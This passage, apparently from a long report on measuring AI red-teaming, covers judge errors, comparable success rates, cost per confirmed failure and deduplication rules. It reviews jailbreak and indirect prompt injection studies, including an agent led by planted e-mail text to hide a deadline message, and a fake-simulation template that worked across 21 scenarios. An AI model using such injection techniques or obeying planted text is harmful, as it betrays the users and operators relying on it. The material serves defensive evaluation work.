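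The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from five attacks on four open models. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to last place after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that were harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that four common judges did little better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies. This seems to conflict with the table above, where the best judge agreed with the human on all but 17 of 1,040 replies. Much of the difference probably comes from the sample. An automatic judge had already labelled every reply in it harmful, rightly or wrongly, so it left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. A judge can therefore do well over a whole run and still do badly on the replies that determine the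 number of failures.

Adding judges has limited benefit. On several kinds of request, the judges nearly all agreed with each other but disagreed with the human labels. A majority vote like AutoRISE's can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that all three share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, because they are less likely to all be false positives.

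### Three success rates

Even a perfect judge would leave a gap between the success rates per attempt and per scenario. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker makes *k* independent attempts at a scenario, the rate per scenario is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) labels these two rates ASR@1 and ASR@N. With a group of attackers, the scenario can count as beaten if any member succeeds. If member *j* makes *k<sub>j</sub>* attempts with a chance *p<sub>j</sub>* each time, the group's rate is

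$$1-\prod_j (1-p_j)^{k_j}$$

Suppose an attacker model succeeds in 2% of attempts in every scenario. With 100 attempts per scenario, it would succeed at least once in 87% of them (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Now suppose 20 people have the same 2% chance per attempt and each makes five attempts per scenario. A typical member would succeed at least once in about 10% of the scenarios, and the group as a whole in 87%. Comparing the model's 2% per-attempt rate with the group's 87% would make people look more than 40 times better, although both sides made the same number of attempts with the same chance of success.

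An average success rate per attempt doesn't determine the rate per scenario. Another attacker might succeed 20% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average is also 2%, but after 100 attempts per scenario it would still have succeeded in only one of the ten.

The cost formula requires the success rate per attempt. At three cents an attempt, a 2% success rate means an average of $1.50 per success. If a paper reports that an attacker beat 87% of scenarios, readers can't calculate the cost per success without the number of attempts.

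### When success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. It treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, defined by what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as its budget and access.

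On this view, two rates are comparable if they have *conceptual coherence* and *measurement validity*. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the underlying probabilities would give us evidence about the claim. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail this condition. Measurement validity means that the reported numbers are good estimates of the underlying probabilities.

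Generation Exploitation's published comparison with GCG fails the first condition. The reported success rates on a Llama 2 model were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got eight replies under each of 49 settings and picked the most promising of the 392. With that many tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

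Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 49 replies per request under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 rose with the randomness of the replies, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. In another test, they gave a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at high randomness and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Repetition may therefore explain much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods.

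A measurement can be invalid because the requests aren't harmful. That earlier study had a category of ten requests about political activities that were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. An attacker would get cheap "failures" from such a list without finding anything wrong with the target.

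Judge errors can also make the numbers invalid. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate is then

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real failures on the first system and 90% on the second, with false alarm rates of 16% and 30%. Using the same judge for both systems, even with equal overall accuracy, is therefore not enough to make their measured failure rates comparable.

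The argument rests on case studies from well-known papers, so it doesn't establish how often comparisons go wrong, though the review by Wan and colleagues suggests that unstated criteria are common. It also doesn't apply to exercises meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, because a developer can fix a failure without knowing how often it occurs. But anyone who divides spending by the number of failures and compares the result across methods is using red-teaming as a measurement and has to meet both conditions.

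### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a tester learns from a run that finds no failures. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A target that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 0.5% chance of completing 520 attempts without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 59% chance. If 520 attempts produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

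If a model fails at rate *p*, a test needs about 3/*p* attempts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. That is 299 attempts for a failure rate of one in 100, 2,995 for one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. At AutoRISE's cost of 1.5 cents per attempt on its harder targets, 300,000 attempts would cost $4,500. Checking the judge's false alarms could easily cost more. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the replies and each cost $10 to check, that would add $30,000.

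The attempts also have to be independent, which variations on one template are not. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between members. A set of 520 such prompts carries about as much information as 153 independent ones. Generating more variants is cheap but adds little evidence.

Kaur also asks how far a result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities, a risky failure rate *p<sub>u</sub>* and an acceptable rate *p<sub>s</sub>*. A clean run multiplies the odds of the risky rate by

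$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

If the risky failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 attempts without a failure multiply the odds of the risky rate by only 0.77, while a single failure in those attempts would multiply them by 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the run without failures is the stronger evidence and cuts the odds by a factor of about 14. With 520 attempts and an acceptable rate half the risky one, a single failure is more informative than no failures when the risky rate is below about one in 750.

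When a human expert adapts each attack to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often such a campaign succeeds against a risky model than against an acceptable one. If it would break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates. If it would break 90% of both, a failed campaign is not evidence either way.

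These percentages are invented, and estimating the real ones would require models already known to be risky or acceptable. The expert also may not be the cheaper source of evidence. At 1.5 cents each, 4,400 prompts would cost $66, less than the $100 for an hour of an expert's time, provided that someone can write that many truly independent prompts. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions, and leaves open how well adaptive attacks work when failures are very rare.

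### The cost of a confirmed failure

A low price per flagged case can hide a much higher price per real one. Let *a* be the cost of producing a flagged case, *v* the cost of checking it, and *q* the precision. For *N* flagged cases the total cost is *N*(*a* + *v*), and *qN* of them turn out to be real. The *N* cancels:

$$\text{cost per confirmed failure} = \frac{a+v}{q}$$

Suppose an attacker model produces 1,000 flagged cases at $1 each, a reviewer spends $10 checking each one, and 30% are real failures. The total is $11,000 for 300 confirmed failures, or $36.67 each, compared with $1 per flagged case. Making the attacks free would save only $3.33 per confirmed failure, while raising the share of flagged cases that are real to 60% would save $18.33.

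Precision also tends to fall as the target gets safer, because real successes become rarer while false alarms do not. Suppose AutoRISE's judges flagged 90% of real jailbreaks and 3% of harmless replies (again, invented rates). On the easier targets, where they flagged 43% of attempts, about 96% of the flags would be real, and the cost per real jailbreak would stay at about seven cents. On the harder targets, where they flagged 5%, only about 41% would be real, and the cost would rise from 29 cents to 70 cents, before paying anyone to check the flags. The harder targets would then be almost ten times as expensive to break as the easier ones, instead of four times.

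This calculation leaves out missed failures, so the lowest cost per confirmed failure isn't always the best value. At $10 a check, reviewing everything that OpenAI Moderation flagged in the study by Wan and colleagues would cost about $45 per successful attack found, compared with $12 for the HarmBench classifier and $14 for Llama Guard. But Llama Guard found 45 of the 48 successful attacks, while the HarmBench classifier found 27. The 18 additional successes would cost $320 in extra checking, or about $18 each, and most developers would presumably want them.

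### Errors in human reports

Reports from human red-teamers need the same correction. A tester can mistake a harmless reply for a dangerous one, break the rules or report a fluke. Reviewers can be wrong too, and those in Ganguli and colleagues' study often disagreed with one another. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who knows programming can tell whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

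Suppose, again with invented figures, that people produce reports at $50 each, that checking each report costs $10 and that 80% of the reports are real. Each confirmed failure then costs $75. The attacker model in the earlier illustration produced reports at $1 each, a fiftieth of the human price, but its confirmed failures cost $36.67 each, about half the human figure.

Excluding duplicates could reverse which method has the lower cost per failure. If half of the human red-teamers' confirmed failures were distinct, but only one in ten of the attacker model's were, each distinct failure would cost $150 with human red-teamers and $367 with the attacker model.

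## When two failures count as one

Suppose the bakery's assistant refuses to name the secret ingredient in the ginger cake but reveals it to a customer who asks for the recipe as a poem. The same trick works for the bakery's nineteen other secrets. A tester could report one failure or twenty, so if the work cost $200, the cost per distinct failure is either $200 or $10. In the cost formula, this choice changes *u*, the share of confirmed failures that are distinct. Calculating *u* therefore requires a rule for when two failures are the same.

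### Five rules

The most fine-grained rule merges only attacks with identical text. A program can apply it without judgement, but two attacks that differ by one comma count as separate failures. The twenty poem requests count as twenty failures because each names a different secret.

A rule of *similar meaning* usually compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists are often compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The tester picks a cutoff and merges texts that score above it. This method doesn't separate what the attacker wants from how the attacker asks. Twenty poems about cake recipes would probably merge into one failure, while poems about recipes, wages and alarm codes might not, even though they use the same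 trick.

Under the *same technique* rule, the poems count as one failure. The tester needs a list of techniques to apply this rule, though, and many attacks combine several. Under the *same scenario* rule, each goal reached counts as one failure, so the poems count as twenty. This rule is easy to apply because the scenarios exist before testing starts, but whoever writes them also sets the maximum number of failures anyone can find.

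Under the *same cause* rule, two failures count as one if a single fix removes both. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, since it counts the fixes needed. However, the count depends on which fix the developer chooses. A filter that blocks requests for poems would stop all twenty attacks but not requests for a song, so the poem and the song would count as separate failures. They would count as one if the developer instead trained the assistant to keep secrets in any format, since that would stop both.

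These rules run roughly from finest to coarsest, but technique and scenario don't fit neatly into that order. Either can give the larger count:

| Rule | One technique, twenty scenarios | Twenty techniques, one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 20 | 20 |
| Similar meaning | 1 to 20, depending on the cutoff | 1 to 20, depending on the cutoff |
| Same technique | 1 | 20 |
| Same scenario | 20 | 1 |
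| Same cause | Probably 1 | 1 to 20, depending on the fix |

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Data from a public competition in late 2025 show how much the rule matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and government institutes. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models.

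In each of the 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the contestant could plant text in one place, such as the body of an e-mail the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent messages, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read without mentioning it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A judge model then scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

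Contestants made 271,588 attempts. They saw the agent's response to each one and chose which to submit for judging, which produced 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. These totals exclude repeats of an identical text against the same model in the same scenario, but the same text counts again when used on a second model or in a second scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues studied techniques by having a model label every submission with up to eight strategies, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, had models summarise the clusters and condense the list, and checked the result by hand. This left 27 strategies, such as planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt or claiming to be an administrator. The strategies' success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% per attempt.

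Dividing the prize money by each of these counts gives a ladder of costs:

| What counts as one | Number | Prize money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 271,588 | $0.15 |
| Submission | 67,634 | $0.59 |
| Success, after removal of identical texts | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| Scenario | 41 | $976 |
| Strategy | 27 | $1,481 |

The competition's cost per strategy is 320 times its cost per success. One could go further and say that every success had the same cause, that the agents follow instructions in material they were only supposed to read, in which case the competition found one failure for $40,000.

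The figures in the two bottom rows are less certain than they look. Dziemian and colleagues excluded the four pilot-round scenarios from their reported results, and dividing by the remaining 37 gives $1,081 per scenario. The count of 27 strategies depends on where they stopped condensing clusters. If they had kept the 1,000 or so clusters, the cost would have been about $40 per cluster, though some may contain no successes. The average attempt also used four strategies, so the 8,648 successes don't divide neatly among the 27. Dziemian and colleagues note that some contestants may have repeated one strategy across many attempts. They left such repeats in because they didn't know the right way to remove them.

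As with HackAPrompt, the prizes are only part of the cost. If each attempt also took ten cents of computation (an invented figure), that would add $27,000. Checking the successes would also raise the cost per success, because the organisers tested each attack only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when rerun.

### How the rule changes a comparison

If a change of rule multiplied every cost by the same amount, it would not matter much for comparisons. It doesn't. An earlier Gray Swan competition, held in spring 2025, paid out of a much larger pool. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports $171,800 in prizes, 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes across 44 scenarios, all of which contestants beat. That is about $2.77 per success, compared with $4.63 in the later Arena. But it is $3,905 per scenario, four times the Arena's $976. So the earlier competition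 was cheaper by one rule and far more expensive by the other. (The two also differed in their models and rules, so neither ratio measures how efficient the contestants were.)

The measured gap between two models also depends on how failures are counted. In the Arena, about 1,670 of 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded (8.5%), compared with about 60 of 12,000 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Gemini had 28 times as many failures if every successful attempt counts, but just under three times as many if each scenario counts only once, because contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Claude in 13.

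### One template in twenty-one scenarios

One attack can work in many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues computed embeddings of successful attacks, linked any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and found five linked groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which combined a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

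This counts as 63 failures under the identical-text rule, 21 by scenario, and one by technique. The count by meaning depends on the cutoff. The 2025 competition paper required a similarity above 0.9, and three of the Arena's five groups have an average similarity below 0.85, so the stricter cutoff would probably have split them. Linking attacks in pairs can also put attacks A and C in the same group when they have little in common, because both resemble B.

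It is harder to tell whether the 63 attacks have one cause. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, because the template works across model families. They also reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, which is consistent with a shared weakness. They didn't attempt a proper test, which would mean fixing the weakness in one model and seeing which attacks stop working.

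### Counting combinations

A tester can also combine several rules. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) count a prompt-injection vulnerability as distinct if its combination of consequence, method and place of injection is new. ASPIRE is an automated system from Google that searches for these vulnerabilities in agents. It keeps a map of how planted text might travel through the agent, from an inbox or calendar to an action such as sending money. Two attacker models use the map to propose tests, one looking for new kinds of failure and the other extending what has already worked.

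By this rule, ASPIRE found 96 vulnerabilities in an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They involved 43 different consequences but only six methods. He and colleagues report a computing cost of $0.23 to $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability, depending on the attacker model and the benchmark. If each combination cost the maximum, all 96 would cost $192, or $4.47 per consequence and $32 per method.

The combined rule distinguishes how often attacks succeed from how many distinct vulnerabilities they reveal. With only the attacker that extends known successes, 45.5% of tests succeeded and the system found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With only the attacker that looks for new kinds of success, 40.0% of tests succeeded, but the system found 81. A buyer comparing only success rates would have picked the attacker that found fewer distinct vulnerabilities.

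He and colleagues also provide some evidence on causes. They repeated the search with each of three existing defences switched on, and the number of distinct vulnerabilities fell from 96 to 89, 84 and 78. If most of the 96 had a common cause that one of these defences removed, the drop should have been much larger. The test is weak because each defence faced a new search, which could replace blocked attacks with new ones, so the totals don't show how many of the original 96 survived.

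### Why attacker models repeat themselves

An attacker model rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second method of attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the effect of this reward over three training runs. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. A judge marked every attack as a success or a failure, and training made the successful ones more likely. After every second round, the target, a small model, also learned to refuse attacks that had worked.

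Tava measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. This ratio, *attack diversity retention*, started at 1 and fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 rounds in all three runs. Over the same period, the share of goals that the attacker reached on its first try rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the source of the narrowing and found that, from the first round onward, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Attacks were also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if their closest relative in the previous round had succeeded. The reward therefore favours a cluster of similar attacks, and the next round contains more of them. By the last four rounds of the new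 run with an updated target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. The other attacks still worked about half the time, so failure does not explain why they became rare.

In the three original runs, the typical success rate per attempt in training rose from 4.2% to 40.1%, so at a constant price per attempt, the cost per success fell by almost a factor of ten. The cost per distinct failure also fell only if *u* dropped by a smaller factor. That is far from certain because most attacks opened the same way, and Tava didn't count distinct failures.

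### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed the method behind the OpenAI reward described earlier in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A model first writes a long and varied list of goals. The attacker then makes several attacks in a row on the same goal, and each one gets a higher reward if it differs from the most similar attack before it. To keep the attacker from being rewarded just for a difference in topic, the researchers removed the part of the embedding that reflects the goal and compared the rest, which they treat as style.

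They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. Success rates here are per attempt, and a higher diversity score means more varied attacks:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier diversity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

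The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but its attacks were about seven times as diverse. That is probably a good trade for a tester who wants distinct failures. However, the attacker mostly didn't follow the goals on its list. Under a stricter test, which counted only attacks that got the target to do the specific thing assigned, the multi-step versions succeeded about 3% of the time. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

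Attackers can exploit a variety bonus just as they exploit a judge. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could easily seem varied by adding arbitrary text, so the team penalised long attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. They can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term produced more varied successes in one set-up, with slightly worse performance on familiar goals. Adding it to the set-up that had otherwise worked best made training collapse.

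A second remedy is to sort attacks into a grid, for instance by type of harm and style of attack, and keep an archive of the best one in each cell. A new attack competes only with others in its cell, so one reliable trick can't push out everything else. This takes human work. *DiveR-CT* reports that an earlier method of this kind needed attacks written by people to start its archive, and Beutel and colleagues note that someone must also decide which kinds of variety to include. The grid limits what the search can find, as a list of scenarios does.

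The third remedy is to train the attacker against many targets, in the hope that no single trick will work on all of them. The evidence for this is weak. Tava compared an attacker facing a fixed target with one facing a target that kept learning. After 12 rounds, diversity retention was 0.50 against the fixed target and 0.89 against the changing one. After 24 rounds the figures were 0.52 and 0.55, so the changing target delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Each condition had only one run, each update to the target was small, and a single target that changes slightly is a poor substitute for several different ones.

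### Measuring variety

Counting distinct failures does not show whether they are spread evenly or bunched together. ASPIRE's results include the *Gini–Simpson index*, which is the chance that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of failures in category *k*, the index is

$$D_{\text{Simp}} = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

This *D* is unrelated to the number of distinct failures in the cost formula. Suppose a tester finds ten failures at the bakery, seven with poems, two with songs and one with a fake memo from the owner. The index is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. If the split were four, three and three, it would be 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three categories.

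He and colleagues also report *normalised entropy*, which gives more weight to rare categories:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Here *K* is the number of categories, and a perfectly even spread scores 1. The uneven bakery example scores 0.73, and the more even one scores 0.99.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, the Gini–Simpson index for ASPIRE's six methods was 0.67, the same as for three equally common methods. The attacker model had little effect on the spread of methods but a large effect on the spread of consequences. The index for consequences was 0.74 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.48 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose successes were concentrated in fewer kinds of harm.

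Neither index can replace a count of distinct failures, because three failures, one in each of three categories, score the same as 300 spread evenly over those categories. Different measures of variety can also move in opposite directions. In one of Tava's runs, the attacks became more evenly spread over the strategy categories, which would raise the Gini–Simpson index from 0.60 to 0.72. Within each category, though, the attacker wrote nearly the same attack each time, and the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell by more than a third. A third measure, based on shared three-word phrases, hardly changed in Tava's later experiments even as the embeddings converged.

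Beutel and colleagues say there is no agreed measure of attack diversity. In their table, attacks from the earlier bonus scored four times as high on diversity as those from plain training, yet the attacks looked much alike when the team read them. Reading a sample is slow, but it seems hard to do without.

### People repeat themselves too

Human red-teamers also produce clusters. In the Arena, the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the successes, averaging roughly 150 each, while the other 414 averaged two or three. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers showed a similar concentration.

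Prizes can encourage people to repeat the same attack, much as a success-only reward encourages a model to. The spring 2025 competition paid partly for the total number of successes, so contestants with a working template had good reason to try it on every target. It also paid for being the first to break a target, which works more like a diversity bonus.

Contestants' findings can also overlap. Nine people contributed to one of the Arena's five groups of similar attacks. They may have copied one another, or all have known the technique beforehand. The other four groups, including the simulation template that worked in 21 scenarios, each came from a single person. If the contestant who used that template had not taken part, the cost per success would hardly have changed, but the organisers might never have seen the template.

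## The cost of the next failure

A developer deciding whether to pay for another round of red-teaming needs to know the *marginal cost*, the expected spending needed to find one more distinct failure. The average cost so far is a poor guide to this, because the failures already found were probably the easy ones.

A *discovery curve*, which plots the number of distinct failures found against total spending, shows the difference. In the bakery, the first $50 might reveal that the assistant gives away the secret ingredient in a poem, in a song and in reply to a fake memo from the owner. The next $50 might produce mostly more poems and only one new failure. The average cost is then $25 per failure, but the latest one cost $50. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens, so the average can still look good long after further spending has stopped finding much.

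### Counting what turned up once

Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects and want to know whether another night would bring a new species. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this from the catch so far. If *n* finds include *f*<sub>1</sub> kinds that turned up exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next find is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

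If the finds are independent, each was equally likely to come last. The last find was new only if no other find was of the same kind. The chance that it was new is therefore the share of finds that are the only one of their kind, and the chance that the next find will be new is almost the same.

Suppose an attacker model produces 1,000 successes at $5 each, including the cost of failed attempts and checking. These successes use 100 different techniques, 20 of which appear only once. The average cost is $50 per technique, but the next success has only a 2% chance (20/1,000) of using a new one. Finding another technique therefore takes about 50 more successes, or $250.

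The number of finds cancels out of this calculation. In the notation of the cost formula:

$$\text{average cost} = \frac{C}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{marginal cost} \approx \frac{C}{f_1}$$

A developer who has already sorted the failures into kinds can estimate the marginal cost by dividing the same bill by the number of one-offs. The estimate is rough when there are few one-offs. By chance, the 20 one-offs could have been 14 or 26, which would put the marginal cost at $357 or $192. If there are no one-offs, the formula gives an infinite cost, which means that new kinds are too rare to measure with that sample.

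The estimate also depends on the rule for when two failures are the same. If only identical texts count as repeats, nearly every success is a one-off and the next failure seems to cost only $5. A very coarse rule makes the next failure seem too expensive. The Arena's list of 27 strategies, for instance, is probably too condensed to show the rare techniques that the estimate relies on.

Average and marginal cost can rank people and attacker models differently. Suppose human red-teamers attacked the same target for $3,000 and found 20 techniques, 15 of them only once. Their average cost is $150 per technique, three times the attacker model's $50, but their marginal cost is $200, less than the model's $250. On these figures, the next $1,000 should go to people. This assumes that techniques new to the red-teamers are also new to the developer. If the attacker model had already found five of those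 15 techniques many times, only the other ten would count, and the red-teamers' marginal cost would be $300.

### Attackers that learn

The estimate treats each success as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. An attacker who learns violates both assumptions. A contestant who finds a working template and submits it 60 times adds 59 repeats, which lower the estimated chance of finding something new. But the contestant may have stopped exploring because the template was profitable rather than because there was nothing left to find.

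An attacker model with a variety bonus causes the opposite error. The bonus steers it away from failures it has already found, so its next success is more likely to be new than estimated. Training also changes the attacker, so failures found only once in the early rounds are weak evidence of what the final version would produce.

The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that the current method can find. If an attacker model never writes in Welsh, the estimate excludes every failure that requires Welsh, even if a Welsh speaker could find it cheaply.

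A partial remedy is to treat each person, or each separate training run, as one draw. The number of techniques that only one contestant found, divided by the number of contestants, estimates how many new techniques one more contestant would add. This estimate still works if people adapt within their own attempts, as long as they don't copy each other.

The Arena's results allow a crude version of this calculation. Four of its five groups of near-identical attacks each came from a single contestant. With 464 contestants, that suggests one new group for every 116 additional contestants, or $10,000 in prizes, compared with an average of $8,000 per group so far. Four groups are far too few to rely on, but the two costs are close, as one would expect if the competition had not come near to finding all such groups.

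### What fuzzing suggests

Software testers have much more data on discovery curves from *fuzzing*, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But each doubling of the number of machines added only a roughly constant number of new bugs, so the cost of each further bug grew exponentially.

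They imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs after a month, and that 2.5 million machines then find five critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with five million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month, and one with 250 million would find at most five.

Böhme and Falk simulated these larger fleets instead of running them. They divided the timings from ordinary runs, as if one machine had worked two, four or eight times as fast. This ignores the overhead of coordinating many machines, so they regard their figures as a lower bound.

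Their explanation uses a model that Böhme proposed in 2018, which treats software testing as species discovery. If an input has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of triggering kind *i*, the expected number of kinds found after *n* inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

A kind of failure that one input in 1,000 triggers will usually appear within about a thousand inputs. If a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, each doubling of *n* reveals roughly the same number of new kinds. Suppose half of a tester's random attempts on the bakery's assistant succeed through one technique, a quarter through another, an eighth through a third, and so on. The tester would need about 1,000 attempts to find ten techniques and about a million to find 20. At AutoRISE's 1.5 cents per attempt, the first ten would cost about $15 and the next ten nearly $16,000.

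On a curve like this, the marginal cost rises in proportion to total spending and the number of one-offs stays about the same, so developers can check which curve they are on by counting one-offs as they spend more. In the earlier illustration, $5,000 had produced 20 one-offs. If there are still about 20 after another $5,000, Böhme and Falk's pattern fits, and the second $5,000 will have found about 14 new techniques (20 × ln 2) at an average of $360 each. If there are 40, the marginal cost is still $250 and returns have not started to diminish.

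The pattern doesn't hold if every kind is equally likely or if only one kind is left to find. It also overestimated progress on some programs. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more of the program's branches in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, progress suddenly sped up. When Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months, they found two separate phases, each with its own steady rate per doubling.

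It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, because Böhme and Falk tested fuzzers and nobody in the Arena study plotted distinct techniques against attempts. It probably applies best to an unchanging attacker model that writes thousands of attacks from one instruction, since such a model samples from a fixed range of ideas much as a fuzzer does. It applies less well to a person who reads a refusal and thinks of a different approach. Some practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of a bug by orders of magnitude. The exponential cost applies to running more of the same fuzzer, and a good human red-teamer may be more like a better fuzzer.

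Attacker models on a fixed budget may repeat similar attacks. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) says that as targets become safer, a system may have to rely on a few highly effective strategies and topics to increase its coverage, which can make its attacks less diverse.

Sharing discoveries also matters. In a small experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that each learned from its own results but didn't share them. Together they did little better than 32 that didn't learn at all. Red-teaming competitions may waste effort in a similar way, since prizes give contestants a reason to keep successful attacks to themselves.

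A developer still has to decide when to stop testing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing, including the cost of handling each bug, with the cost of responding to the vulnerabilities it would have prevented. For example, if a new attack technique costs $250 to find and $150 to fix, and an incident would cost $50,000, finding it is worth the money if the technique would otherwise have more than a 0.8% chance of causing an incident. If the cost of finding the next technique rises to $2,000, that chance has to be above 4.3%. The chance may well fall as the cost rises, because techniques that testers rarely find are often hard for attackers to find too.

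### Straight lines in the Arena

The Arena results seem to contradict all this. When Dziemian and colleagues plotted successful attacks against attempts for each of the 13 models, the lines were close to straight. Successes showed no sign of levelling off for either Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest.

For a few models, including Gemini, the line became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the line turned sharply upward when contestants discovered templates that worked across many scenarios. The number of attempts per success therefore held steady or fell as the competition went on.

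But these lines count every success, so a repeated failure raises them as much as a new one. In the species model, if attempts succeed at a constant rate, total successes keep growing linearly while the number of distinct kinds of failure levels off.

The two curves can be far apart, as they were for Gemini. With only 37 scenarios to beat, about 98% of the successes against it came in scenarios that had already been beaten. After the last scenario was beaten, the marginal cost per scenario was infinite, but the marginal cost per success was still as low as before. A developer collecting training data could reasonably have kept paying, but one who wanted to know which scenarios were vulnerable should have stopped.

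The straight lines also don't prove that individual contestants had constant returns. People could switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, so a contestant who ran out of ideas on one scenario could move to an easier one. The lines could also be straight because some contestants improved while others ran out of ideas.

### The gap between attacker and target

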